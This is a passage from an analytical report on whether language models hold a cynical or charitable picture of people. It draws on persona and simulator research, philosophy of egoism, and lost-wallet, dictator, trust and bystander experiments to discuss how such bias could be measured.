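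Another argument for this view is that fiction often rewards decency and punishes vice. This is also plausible, but the available evidence is thin and concerns mood. Dodds and colleagues tracked the happiness of the words in three nineteenth-century novels and found that *Moby Dick* and *Crime and Punishment* end unhappily, while *The Count of Monte Cristo* becomes happier at the end. *The Count of Monte Cristo* is about revenge, so the happiness of a novel's words is a poor guide to how well its characters behave. A story can also reward decency without portraying it as common. If a thief steals a wallet in the first chapter and goes to prison in the last, the model has still read about a theft, even if it also learns that thieves get caught.

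### Text or post-training

If a tuned model expects people to behave better than they do, its pretraining text is only one possible cause. Preference tuning favours responses that people like, and people tend to like agreeable ones. An assistant could therefore learn to talk kindly about strangers during tuning, even if its base model did not.

Marks and Vollberg raise both explanations for the asymmetry they found between gains and losses, and they take the result from their one base model as a sign that the training text contributes to it. But that model was the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The only tuned Llama 3.1 model in their main experiment was the 70-billion-parameter version, which was the one exception to the pattern. The base model also received differently worded prompts, and its provider withdrew it before the researchers could test it again. The study therefore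 can't show what post-training did to any particular model.

A better test would give the same task to a base model and to the tuned model that developers made from it. If m_base and m_tuned are the probabilities that each gives to the return of a wallet, the tuned model's error splits into two parts:

m_tuned − r = (m_tuned − m_base) + (m_base − r)

The first part is the effect of post-training, and the second is the error that was already there. Suppose again that 70% of finders return the wallet and that the tuned model estimates 90%. If the base model estimates 88%, 18 of the 20 points of excess charity were there before post-training. If it estimates 70%, post-training produced all 20. If it estimates 55%, the base model was too cynical by 15 points, and post-training raised the estimate by 35. Testing only the tuned model would show the same 20-point overestimate in all three cases.

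The comparison would be difficult to carry out. A base model may respond to a survey question by writing more survey questions, and a tuned model may respond to the opening of a story with advice about lost property. Researchers would need a format that works for both, and they would need to check what the base model had trained on. For Olmo 3, a copy saved before the developers added instructions and worked reasoning to its training data would be a cleaner starting point.

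Even clear evidence that a base model is too charitable would not show which text caused it. Flattering self-descriptions could produce that result, but so could advice, fiction or the way the model generalizes from unrelated passages. Researchers would have to change the training text and retrain the model to tell these causes apart.

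## The view that a base model predicts writers and holds no opinion of people

A third view is that a base model has no overall picture of people, because it predicts whichever writer seems to have written the text. It will continue a cynic's text cynically and a charity worker's text warmly, and neither continuation is the model's own opinion. Both of the previous views assume that the model has one picture of people, which is either too dark or too kind.

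### Writers who disagree

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a language model sometimes roughly estimates the beliefs and aims of whoever seems to have written the text so far, and that this estimate affects what it writes next. He illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its writers believe one set of statements, a third believe a different set, and a third believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single writer, and nothing in the text identifies which kind.

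Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles, each ten statements long. Of the articles it then generated, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author and 36% only with an author who believes everything. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an article. When Andreas set the internal state to its average value for A articles, the network produced A statements 89% of the time.

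It makes little sense to ask whether this network believes A or B. Andreas draws the same conclusion about real models. If the writers in a corpus disagree about something, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold a belief about it, because the beliefs belong to the individual writers it is predicting. Writers certainly disagree about whether most people are selfish.

Real writers are harder to classify, but Andreas describes some evidence from real text. In one experiment, a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews developed a single internal unit that tracked whether a review was favourable. Its training data did not include the star ratings, yet this unit predicted whether they were high or low with 92% accuracy, and researchers could make the network write praise or complaints by fixing the unit's value. Another experiment asked a language model questions whose most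 common answer online is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of its answers were truthful. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. The apparent writer clearly affects the answers, although 42% were still wrong with the professor prompt.

### Role play

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) compare a chatbot to an improvising actor. Their main example is a game of twenty questions in which a player tells a chatbot to think of an object. The chatbot gives answers consistent with its earlier ones without settling on an object. If the player gives up and regenerates the final reply several times, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. They argue that a model similarly keeps open a range of characters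 who could have produced the text so far.

This view comes partly from the pseudonymous writer Janus, who in 2022 described language models as simulators that can run many different characters. On this account, a model relates to its characters roughly as the laws of physics relate to people. The same laws govern a thief and someone who returns lost property, but that doesn't make the laws dishonest.

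Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a base model has no "true authentic voice". Users who coax a chatbot into abusing them show that the model can produce an abusive character, but not that this character is the model's true self. By the same reasoning, a misanthropic rant from a base model shows little more than that the web contains misanthropic writing.

Later work supports the claim that base models distinguish between characters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studied patterns of internal activity that correspond to four character traits, and found them within the first 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked tuned models to play 275 roles and looked for the main ways the models' internal activity differed between roles. When they ran one model's answers through its base version, they found almost the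 same differences. This shows that the base model can tell such characters apart, but because a tuned model wrote the answers, it doesn't show how often the base model would produce those characters by itself.

Base models also seem to preserve the variety of human writers better than tuned models do. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their tuned versions on conversations from Reddit, chatbot logs and task-based dialogues. The base models assigned roughly the same probability per token to human remarks as to their own output. The tuned models assigned a much higher probability to their own output, which suggests that their style had narrowed. However, these tests concern how people talk and do not measure how a model expects them to behave.

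### The wallet sentence in three genres

The lost wallet shows what this view implies for measurement. Suppose that "A stranger found the wallet and..." could come from a news report, a forum post or a reference text, and call it a bad ending if the stranger keeps the money. The probability of a bad ending is then a weighted sum:

P(bad | prompt) = Σ P(genre | prompt) × P(bad | genre, prompt)

Suppose the model gives news a weight of 0.3, forums 0.3 and reference text 0.4, and bad endings have a probability of 0.6 in news, 0.4 in forums and 0.1 in reference text. These figures are invented. The model's overall probability of a bad ending is then 0.18 + 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.34.

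If the prompt also has a heading that marks the text as a research report, and such headings are six times as common in reference text as in the other two genres, the weights become 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and the probability of a bad ending falls to 0.18. If the prompt instead begins with a police appeal for witnesses, the weights might be 0.9 for news and 0.1 for forums, which gives a probability of 0.58. The model and its predictions within each genre are the same in both cases. A researcher who tried only one of these prompts and reported the result as the model's view of people would mostly have measured the effect of the prompt.

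The model's own output also changes the weights. If the first story ends in theft, the text looks more like news, and the weight on news rises from 0.3 to 0.53. A second wallet story in the same text would then have a 0.47 probability of ending badly, compared with 0.27 if the first stranger had returned the wallet. One chance ending can therefore give the rest of a long text a consistently gloomy or cheerful outlook, which a reader could mistake for a settled opinion. Similarly, when two runs from the same short description produce simulated people with conflicting traits, Kang and colleagues do not count this as an error, because the description fits many different people.

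Any probability can be split up this way, so the formula itself is not evidence for this view. The view depends on predictions differing widely between genres or writers, and on the model adjusting the formula's weights as more clues appear in the text.

### Opinions and expectations

Suppose a base model writes monologues for two characters. A retired detective says that people will steal anything that isn't nailed down, and a parish priest says that most people are kinder than they think. These are the characters' opinions, and they don't show which character is right. But if each character then tells a story about a stranger who finds a wallet, the model also has to assign probabilities to what the stranger might do.

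That probability can depend on the storyteller, since a detective will tell more stories about theft. It can also depend on details that matter in anyone's story, such as how much money is in the wallet and whether anyone is watching. A model that learns these regularities once and applies them to every writer will predict many kinds of text better. The detective and the priest can therefore disagree completely about human nature while the model uses the same expectations about strangers to predict both of their stories.

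In one of Andreas's examples, Pat is about to watch someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum, a demonstration Pat has never seen before. The model wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first, then added that this is incorrect because there is no air resistance. The example shows that a text predictor can give a character a false belief and still describe the physics correctly. The model was an early tuned one, though, so the example does not show what a base model would do.

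This is also why some critics object to calling language models simulators or imitators. To predict the results section of a paper about lost wallets, a model has to estimate what the finders did. Imitating the paper's author is not enough, because the author learned this by running the experiment. The model's estimate can be right or wrong even if the model has no opinion about human nature.

The claim that a base model has no opinion of people is therefore more convincing for the opinions expressed in its output than for its expectations about how people behave. Cynicism, as defined for models, concerns those expectations.

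### The default when context is thin

A base model has to assign probabilities even when the prompt says almost nothing about the writer. In the wallet example, the model gave a bad ending a 34% chance when it saw only the bare sentence. That figure is a default, which researchers can measure with many short prompts.

The default depends on what the developers put in the corpus. If they used more news and less reference text, with weights of 0.6 for news, 0.3 for forums and 0.1 for reference text, the default would rise to 0.49, even if the model's predictions within each genre stayed the same. Kang and colleagues argue that base models approximate what people would write, but acknowledge that this assumes a representative corpus. A model can reproduce every writer in its corpus accurately and still have a poor default if the corpus contains too many writers of one kind.

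Some defaults are stable enough to distinguish one family of models from another. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked models for the greatest or worst thing ever, using 54 variations of the prompt. For the greatest thing, the base version of Google's Gemma 2 2B ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher than Meta's Llama 3.2 3B did, while Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing.

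The difference also carried over into reward models, which developers make from language models and use to score responses during post-training. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from tuned versions of Gemma and Llama on the same preference data. The gap between them narrowed during training, but largely removing it took roughly 100,000 or more pairs of ranked responses. A gap between Qwen, a third model family, and the other two remained even after 100,000 pairs.

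This is good evidence that a base model can have a default that persists when the wording changes and affects later training. But ranking "love" above "freedom" is not an estimate of how people behave, and the prompts were all similar short questions. The study also compares models with each other, so it cannot show whether either is too harsh or too charitable about people. If anything, the differences between model families make it less likely that the web gives every model the same outlook.

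There are also reasons to expect an assistant to inherit more than vocabulary from its base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the related hypothesis that the assistant's values come from fragments of many writers. Lu and colleagues found that, in the base models they tested, the internal pattern associated with the assistant mainly promoted helpful human characters such as consultants and coaches. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that further training on stories about human characters could transfer those characters' traits to the assistant.

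Giving an assistant a kind character may change the opinions it voices without correcting expectations that all the model's characters share. A friendly consultant can still overestimate how many strangers steal, and may offer the estimate as a helpful warning. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely their account explains assistants, and leave open whether a model could have goals of its own beyond those of the character it plays.

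### What would count against the view

If a model's errors were too harsh in every genre, or too charitable in every genre, that would be evidence against the view. Suppose that 30% of real finders keep the money. The model in the example above is then 30 points too harsh in news and 10 points too harsh in forum posts, but 20 points too charitable in reference text. No single attitude to people fits all three. A second model might give bad endings probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45 in the same genres. These also vary with the prompt, but all are too harsh, so it would be reasonable to call this model cynical about lost wallets whichever writer it is predicting.

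Researchers can't confirm the view just by showing that a model's answers depend on the prompt. They need to compare its predictions in several genres with how people actually behave, including genres in which the writer has no obvious reason to select bad cases. A questionnaire is only another genre, and the form of the questions can affect the answers.

Even a consistent error could come from the corpus or from the way the model generalizes, so researchers would still have to compare the model with its corpus, genre by genre. With only a news prompt, they could not tell the two models apart, because both give a bad ending a probability of 0.6.

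## The view that a dark picture of people is partly accurate

The fourth view is that some of the apparent bias in the corpus is accurate description. People who answer a survey have reason to make themselves look good. Court transcripts, leaked emails and soldiers' diaries may record what the same people do when they think nobody is watching, or when they are frightened. A model that predicts bad conduct may have learned something that people leave out when they describe themselves.

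This view concerns r, the true rate of good conduct in the notation used for lost wallets. Suppose a model estimates that 60% of finders return a wallet (all figures here are invented). If researchers take r from a survey in which 90% of people say they would return it, the model looks 30 points too cynical. If only 65% of finders actually return it, the model is 5 points too cynical. The true rate also depends on circumstances. If it fell to 30% in a city under siege, an estimate of 40% for a story set there would be too charitable, even if the story sounded grim.

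Candid records, like crime news, are rarely typical. A war diary is better evidence about wars than about peacetime, so it can correct a flattering survey only if we also know how common such circumstances are.

### Hargadon's argument from training data

In *Understanding Humanity* (2026), an essay written with the chatbot Claude, the blogger Steve Hargadon argues that training data reveals human nature. He calls the patterns that a model learns from the written record "raw signal" because no historian or philosopher has selected them.

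Hargadon does not think that people write truthfully about themselves. He calls the written record "self-narration", meaning what people chose to claim about their motives and values, and argues that stories spread because they are useful to the groups that tell them. He looks for evidence about human nature in how people tell these stories. If thousands of unrelated texts described generosity in language associated with reputation and social position, he would treat that as a sign of what generosity is for, whatever the writers said. He concludes that people compete for status, resources and reproductive success within groups held together by shared fictions.

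To test this, Hargadon asked seven chat systems for eight to ten recurring patterns in how people describe themselves, using the same prompt for each. DeepSeek declined to answer. The other six all described generosity as a way to gain status and romantic love as a useful self-deception. Hargadon considers this agreement his best evidence, though he accepts that it could come from similar training data or from exposure to the same writing on evolutionary psychology.

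The essay is commentary, and its experiment can't support its conclusion. Hargadon gave the systems a theory from evolutionary psychology and asked them to describe the gap between what people claim and what their claims reveal, so it is not surprising that they did. The systems were also tuned models, and Hargadon didn't measure their probabilities or the text they learned from. A useful control would have been to give the same systems the opposite theory, that people disguise their kindness as self-interest, and see whether they found equally persuasive patterns.

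Hargadon reports a warning from ChatGPT about "explanatory greed", the tendency of evolutionary accounts to redescribe every motive as adaptive until no evidence could count against them. The essay has this problem when it explains sincere selflessness as a feeling that makes people more convincing when they compete for status. Insincere generosity would fit the theory too, so neither kind would count against it.

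### Psychological egoism

Philosophers have long argued about a more general version of this idea called psychological egoism, the claim that every human action ultimately aims at the good of the person who does it. The claim is about what motivates people and does not imply that they ought to be selfish.

One argument for egoism starts from the satisfaction people get from what they do. LaFollette (1988), in *The Truth in Psychological Egoism*, compares Mother Teresa, who cared for the poor, with J. Paul Getty Jr., who made investments and directed corporations. Each presumably enjoyed the life they had and would have been miserable in the other's. Doing what we want usually makes us happy, whether we want to help people or to make money. An egoist infers that both of them were really after happiness.

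Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century English bishop, argued that taking pleasure in a good deed is not evidence of a selfish motive, because getting something pleases us only if we already wanted it. Someone who feels happy after returning a wallet must have cared about something besides that happiness, such as the owner's relief or her own reputation. Butler's argument does not show that people are often kind, since she may have cared only about her reputation.

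The American philosopher Joel Feinberg added in the twentieth century that a result of an action need not be its purpose. He imagined a man who wants only his own pleasure and has no interest in other people, sport, art or nature. Such a man would struggle to find any pleasure, because most pleasures come from caring about something else. Feinberg also asked egoists what an unselfish action would look like. If no action could count as unselfish, calling an action selfish gives no information about it. We would still need a way to distinguish the finder who was worried about the owner from the one who wanted a reward.

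An egoist can always answer that the real motive was unconscious, but this makes the theory useless as a standard for judging models. If every possible act is selfish by definition, a model that called every kindness selfish would always be right, and no observation could show that it was cynical. The theory would also not help the model predict what people do, because it applies equally to a stranger who returns a lost wallet and one who keeps it.

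Ylikoski (2022), in *Understanding the norm of self-interest*, doubts that people have "ultimate" motives. He suggests starting by assuming that people have selfish, pleasure-seeking, helpful and altruistic impulses, then researching how strong and common each is. A claim about selfishness can then be tested and shown to be wrong. For example, if someone predicts that people return lost wallets only when others could find out, an experimenter could leave some wallets where nobody is watching.

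### The norm of self-interest

Economists have made claims of this more modest kind. Stucke (2009) quotes George Stigler as saying that people follow their self-interest most of the time when it conflicts with the values they profess. Psychologists have since found evidence that people assume much the same about each other, and often overestimate how selfish others are.

In *The norm of self-interest*, first published in 1999, the psychologist Dale Miller (2001) proposed that Western cultures have a norm that self-interest both is and should be a powerful influence on behaviour. The norm leads people to act and speak as though they care more about their material interests than they do. The claim is testable because it concerns material interests. A comment on *The norm of self-interest* (2007), a blog post about Miller's paper, points out that if any psychological benefit is enough, someone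 who goes hungry to feed a hungrier stranger could count as self-interested. That person is clearly not pursuing a material interest.

Miller's theory implies that people sometimes hide their kindness, which is the reverse of the usual suspicion about self-report. According to Ylikoski, they hide it partly because others find selfish explanations more believable, since nobody has much reason to lie about being selfish. A volunteer may therefore say that the work is fun, or good for her career. In one set of experiments, people gave more to charity when they received a product such as a candle in return. The researchers suggested that the exchange let donors act on compassion without admitting to it. Later experiments produced similar results by suggesting an amount to give, so donors may only have used the candle to judge how much was appropriate. But if the original explanation is even partly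 right, a corpus will contain selfish explanations for some acts that were not selfish.

The same theory suggests that people misjudge each other. Miller and Rebecca Ratner reported in 1998 that people expected payment to make others much more willing to give blood, but said it would hardly affect their own willingness. *Self-interest Is Overestimated* reports two preregistered replications, with 800 American and 799 British participants, in which people again overestimated how much self-interest influences others.

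These studies compared people's estimates with what others said they intended to do, so they don't rule out the dark view. Participants may have been right about others and too generous about themselves. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning tested this in 2000 by comparing predictions with actual behaviour in situations that called for generosity or moral restraint. According to Ylikoski, people overestimated how much moral concerns would influence their own behaviour but predicted the behaviour of others fairly accurately. A model that made the same predictions about strangers would therefore be fairly accurate about their behaviour, even if it seemed cynical compared with what they say about themselves.

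Epley and Dunning did not think their results contradicted Miller's. They suggested that self-interest influences people more when the consequences are immediate, as in their experiments, and that people are more likely to overestimate its influence when the consequences are remote. If that is right, the same low expectation of people could be accurate about how they respond to a request for cash on the spot but too cynical about whether they support a policy.

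In trust games, people usually underestimate how trustworthy others are. Ylikoski reports that 80% to 90% of those who receive money typically honour the sender's trust, while senders expect only 45% to 60% to do so. *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie* (Dolan, 2026) describes a recent paper with a similar result for dishonesty. This may be because people find out when they have trusted a cheat, but not when they have refused to trust an honest person. The same lopsided feedback could affect a corpus, since victims can write about being betrayed, but nobody can write about an honest deal that never took place.

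Cynical expectations can also become true because people hold them. Someone who is willing to contribute to a shared project may hold back if she expects everyone else to do the same, and others may take this as evidence that people don't cooperate. Ylikoski notes that in repeated experiments on such contributions, even those who begin by cooperating tend to stop. Economics students might be an example outside the laboratory, since they often behave more selfishly than other students, but it is unclear whether economics courses make people selfish or attract selfish people. Where cynical expectations do lower cooperation, they would be accurate for as long as people held them.

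### Whether cynics are cleverer

Cynics have a reputation for seeing people as they are. If they also reasoned better about other things, that might be a reason to take their view of people more seriously. Stavrova and Ehlebracht tested whether people believe that cynics are cleverer and whether that belief is true.

In one study, 195 Americans read about a cynical person and an idealistic person and chose which should do various tasks. They chose the cynic 70% of the time for intellectual tasks such as solving a maths problem, but 6% of the time for tasks such as cheering up a lovesick teenager. The word "idealistic" may have suggested naivety. When the researchers described the second person's views as "positive" instead, another 190 people chose the cynic for the intellectual tasks 56% of the time. A group of 137 German students, who saw only the two people's answers to a cynicism questionnaire,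 chose the cynic for these tasks 62% of the time.

In two studies of Germans, people with higher test scores tended to be less cynical. Among 9,197 adults, the correlation between cynicism and scores for reasoning, reading, mathematics, science and computer skills was −0.25. The other study followed 879 young people who had taken an ability test between the ages of 16 and 18. Their scores had a correlation of −0.17 with cynicism one to seven years later, which means ability explained only about 3% of the differences in cynicism.

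The largest study covered 192,115 adults in 30 countries. On average, more educated people were less cynical, with a correlation of −0.19. The relationship was strong in Denmark (−0.33) and close to zero in Russia (−0.04), which had the worst score of the 30 on an index of corruption and the rule of law. Singapore was an exception, with a good score but no clear relationship. For each point better a country scored, cynicism on a five-point scale was 0.32 points lower among well-educated people and 0.19 points lower among less educated people. Stavrova and Ehlebracht interpret this as evidence that more competent people adjust their cynicism to their surroundings.

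This somewhat supports the view that a dark picture of people can be accurate, because the people who were probably better informed were more cynical where there was more corruption. But the index measures perceptions of institutions and crime rather than how often strangers cheat, and the two questions about cynicism concerned trust and being taken advantage of, not motives. The correlations also don't show that less educated people were wrong. Stavrova and Ehlebracht point out that education can help people live in safer and friendlier places, so less educated people may meet more people who deserve their distrust.

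They also suggest that fiction encourages the belief that cynics are clever. Characters such as Sherlock Holmes live among more dangerous people than most of us do, so their suspicions tend to be right. Ni and colleagues report that more capable language models trust people less. We have reason to be careful with this report, because the general belief that cynics are clever makes it easy to take the models' ability as evidence that their distrust is accurate.

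### Caution and cynicism

The dark view is partly accurate because rare bad acts can matter more than common good ones. An insurer that pays 98 honest claims and misses 2 expensive frauds may lose money even though nearly all its customers are honest. It therefore needs a way to decide when to check a claim, which is different from estimating how honest its customers are.

Suppose that a missed fraud costs the insurer L and that checking a claim costs C. If p is the probability that a claim is fraudulent, and a check always detects fraud, the insurer should check whenever

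p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L

If a missed fraud costs an insurer £5,000 and a check costs £50, a claim is worth checking when the chance of fraud is above 1%. When 2% of claims are fraudulent, paying one without checking has an expected cost of £100, so the insurer should check it even though the claimant is 98% likely to be honest. If a check costs £500, the threshold rises to 10% and the insurer should pay without checking.

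Now compare two models that the insurer might use. One correctly estimates that 2% of claims are fraudulent, and the other estimates 30%.

| Cost of a check | Threshold | Model that estimates 2% | Model that estimates 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | 1% | Check | Check |
| £500 | 10% | Pay | Check |

Both models recommend checking claims when checks are cheap, so their recommendations in that case do not show which model is cynical. When checks are expensive, only the cynical model still recommends them, and an insurer that followed it would spend £500,000 checking 1,000 claims to prevent £100,000 of fraud. The accurate model's recommendation changes because of the price of the checks, while its estimate of people's honesty stays the same.

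Fraud detectors make mistakes, so the insurer also has to choose how sensitive its detector should be. Suppose it sets the detector to catch 18 of the 20 frauds in those 1,000 claims, and this also flags 49 of the 980 honest ones. Almost three-quarters of the flagged claims would then be honest. This may be a good setting if the next step is a £50 check, but the share of claims flagged would be a bad measure of how dishonest the customers are.

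Psychologists make a similar distinction. Stavrova and Ehlebracht cite error management theory, which holds that people evolved to suspect too much because trusting a cheat often did more harm than doubting an honest person. Such suspicion can be useful even to someone who thinks that most people are honest. *Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart* likewise separately measures how well people distinguish real conspiracies from unverified ones and how readily they believe in conspiracies in general. Someone who rejects every conspiracy theory will be right about the false ones without any skill at telling them from the true ones.

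A language model's advice is weak evidence of cynicism, because a model that predicts only one thief in a crowd of ten thousand may still advise a traveller to keep her wallet in an inside pocket.

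## What a model's picture of people should be judged against

A model is cynical only if its picture of people is worse than the facts support. This report has so far used an invented figure for r, the true rate of returned wallets, but researchers have measured that rate, along with how often people give, cooperate, help and cheat. They have also asked people to explain their own motives, judge other people's motives and forecast how others will behave. A model that looks cynical by one of these standards can look charitable by another.

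### Four possible standards

Observed behaviour is the most direct standard. Researchers set up or film a situation and count what people do. The count can test a model's forecasts and the endings it writes for stories about similar situations. However, the count applies only to the situation the researchers chose, and people who know they are being watched may behave better than usual. The count also doesn't show why people acted as they did.

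Researchers could check the reasons a model gives when it writes as a volunteer or a thief against people's reports of their own motives. But people often flatter themselves. Others hide their kindness, as the work on the norm of self-interest suggests, so researchers can't correct the reports just by assuming that everyone is a little worse than they claim.

A third standard is how other people explain an act. Researchers can describe an employee who reports a fraud at work, then ask both readers and a model why she did it. This is probably the most practical test of how a model explains behaviour, because the model and the readers see the same description. But readers have biases too. In the studies by Brady and colleagues, for example, they overestimated the outrage behind strangers' tweets. A model that agrees with readers therefore shares a common view of people, but that view may be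 wrong.

The last possible standard is the public's forecast of what people will do. Comparing a model's forecasts with the public's shows whether the model expects less of people than the public does, which is perhaps what most of us mean when we call someone a cynic. But the public can also be wrong, so a model that matches its forecasts may still be inaccurate.

A model's picture of how people behave should be judged primarily against observed behaviour, with public forecasts as a useful second comparison. There is no equally good standard for judging its picture of people's motives.

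### Lost wallets in forty countries

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) is the largest study of lost wallets. Research assistants handed in 17,303 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each wallet was a transparent card case containing a key, a shopping list in the local language and three business cards with a man's name and email address. Some also contained the equivalent of $13.45. An assistant walked into a bank, hotel, post office, museum, police station or similar building, told an employee at the counter that the wallet had been lying in the street, asked them to take care of it and left. The researchers then waited 100 days to see whether anyone emailed the owner.

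Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. The rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries. Across the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, where the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15, employees reported 46% of the wallets without money, 61% of those with $13.45 and 72% of those with $94.15.

Fear of getting caught does not seem to explain the pattern, since security cameras, other people at the counter and differences between American states' lost-property laws had no meaningful influence on it. The employees also returned the cash. When the researchers collected some of the reported wallets, more than 98% of the money was still there.

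Most people given a wallet without money did not email the owner, even though the wallet contained the owner's key. Average reporting rates ranged from 14% to 76% across countries.

Cohn and colleagues also asked 299 people to predict the American results, with a cash bonus for the most accurate. On average they expected employees to report 73% of the wallets with no money, 65% of those with $13.45 and 55% of those with $94.15, so they wrongly expected the rate to fall as the amount of money rose. The 279 leading academic economists surveyed did somewhat better, predicting 69%, 69% and 66%, but they did not foresee the actual increase either.

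### Signed error

The signed error of a forecast is the predicted value minus the observed one, which for good conduct is m − r in the notation used earlier. A negative error means the forecast was too harsh, and a positive one means it was too charitable. For bad conduct, such as keeping the wallet, the signs reverse.

Suppose a model forecasts that employees will report 60% of wallets, however much money is inside. The table compares this invented forecast with the public's predictions and the observed rates. The comparison is approximate because the public predicted American results, while the observed rates combine three countries.

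| Money in wallet | Public forecast | Observed | Model | Model minus public | Model minus observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 46% | 60% | −13 | +14 |
| $13.45 | 65% | 61% | 60% | −5 | −1 |
| $94.15 | 55% | 72% | 60% | +5 | −12 |

For the wallet with $94.15, the model predicts a higher return rate than the public does, but its prediction is still 12 points below the actual rate. For the empty wallet, it predicts a lower rate than the public does, but its prediction is 14 points too high. A researcher who compared the model only with public opinion would get the direction of its error wrong in both cases.

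The model's errors average 9 points in size, but its average signed error is only 0.3 points because the overestimates and underestimates nearly cancel out. A model can therefore be unbiased on average and still be wrong about when people are honest, as this one is because its predictions don't account for the money.

Other comparisons suggest that the public is much too pessimistic. World Happiness Report's *Caring and sharing* (2025) compares the reporting rates for lost wallets containing money with a 2019 survey that asked people how likely a stranger would be to return their lost wallet. The actual rate was 1.83 times the expected one. In an earlier experiment in Toronto, residents expected 23% of lost wallets to come back, but more than 80% did. Two-thirds of 200 wallets dropped in 20 North American cities came back, while Americans in the 2019 survey expected 34%.

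This seems hard to reconcile with the forecasters who expected employees to report 73% of empty wallets. The way the 2019 survey asked its question may partly explain the difference. It offered three answers, and the researchers scored "not at all likely" as 0, "somewhat likely" as 0.5 and "very likely" as 1. Someone who thought the chance was 20% and chose the first answer would be counted as expecting 0%, and someone who thought it was 80% and chose the second would be counted as expecting 50%. The survey also left people to imagine the stranger, whereas the forecasters predicted what would happen to a particular kind of wallet. The public may well be too pessimistic about strangers, but the factor of 1.83 doesn't reliably measure by how much.

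People are better at judging how countries compare. Expected and actual wallet-reporting rates had a correlation of 0.62. *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us about Social Capital?*, by Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues, similarly found that countries with more generalized trust had higher reporting rates. A model could also rank countries well while underestimating honesty in all of them. If its estimates were exactly 20 points too low for every country, they would still correlate perfectly with the actual rates, so a test for cynicism also needs to measure the signed error.

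### Why motives are harder to check than acts

The wallet researchers could see whether an email arrived, but not why someone sent it. A key is valuable only to its owner, so to test whether employees cared about the owner, the researchers left the key out of some of the wallets containing $13.45 in the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland. Employees were 9.2 percentage points less likely to report the wallets without a key. A wish for money can't easily explain that difference, so some employees probably cared about the owner.

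Overall, employees reported 61% of these wallets when they contained a key. If the key put nobody off, about 15% of those reports (9.2 of the 61 percentage points) depended on it. This figure doesn't measure how many employees had kind motives, because those who would have reported the wallet without a key may also have been thinking of the owner, who would presumably want the money back.

The effect of the money is harder to interpret. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it contained more money. Cohn and colleagues conclude that people return wallets partly to avoid seeing themselves as thieves. Most people would call that motive conscience, but a psychological egoist would call it self-interest, and more experiments of this kind could not settle the disagreement.

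The same problem arises with a model. If it writes that a woman returned a wallet because she would have felt like a thief if she had kept it, one reader may mark the explanation as selfish and another as decent. Researchers need to decide how to classify such answers before they see them, because choosing afterward would let them make the model look more or less cynical.

Claims about people's motives in general are easier to test than claims about one person's motives. Nobody can check whether a fictional stranger wanted a reward, but there is some evidence against one general explanation a model might give, that people return fuller wallets because they expect bigger rewards. Cohn and colleagues asked people in the same three countries what reward they would expect, and found no sign that they expected more for a wallet with more money.

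### Giving and cooperation in experiments

Economists often measure generosity with the dictator game, in which one person receives some money and decides how much to give to another. The other person has no say, so the decision doesn't depend on whether the giver trusts them. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2024) cites Christoph Engel's meta-analysis of 616 such experiments, in which people gave away 28.3% of the money on average. In the 94 standard dictator games that Capraro and colleagues collected, the average was 30.6%.

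Few people behave like the average, though. In the 41 games with full results, 34.7% of people gave nothing, 25.9% gave half and 8.5% gave everything. A model that predicted everyone would give about 30% would get the average almost exactly right, but would miss the third who gave nothing and the quarter who gave half.

Small changes to the game can make people look much worse. In eight experiments where the first player could also take money from the second, people took more than they gave on average. In another set, people had to choose between giving everything and giving nothing. Only 5% gave everything when the instructions called that choice "boosting" the other player, compared with 29% when the instructions called giving nothing "stealing". The money at stake was the same in both versions, so a single figure for human generosity would be misleading.

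In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each player earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both refuse than if both cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites meta-analyses in which about 37% of people cooperate when they play once. When people play a known number of rounds, cooperation usually falls to between 10% and 20% by the last round.

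Most people therefore don't cooperate in this situation, and a model that predicts they will overestimates how cooperative people are. But some may refuse because they expect the other player to refuse, so the result doesn't show that most people are selfish. The same doubt applies to public-goods games, in which players decide how much to put into a shared pot that the experimenter increases and divides equally. Affonso reports that players contribute an average of 37.7% of what they have.

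In a trust game, one player can send money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to return. Affonso reports that senders typically send about half their money and receivers return about 37% of the tripled amount. At those rates, a sender with £10 would send £5 and the receiver would get £15 and return £5.55, leaving the sender only 55p better off. Ylikoski's figures for trust games make people look more trustworthy because they count the receivers who honour a sender's trust, not the money they return.

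### Bystanders, lies and cheating

In *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), Richard Philpot and colleagues studied street-camera footage of 219 real public conflicts in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and South Africa. In about nine out of ten, at least one bystander did something to help, such as stepping between the people involved or consoling the victim. Someone was more likely to help when more bystanders were present, although a well-known finding in social psychology is that each person is less likely to help in a crowd.

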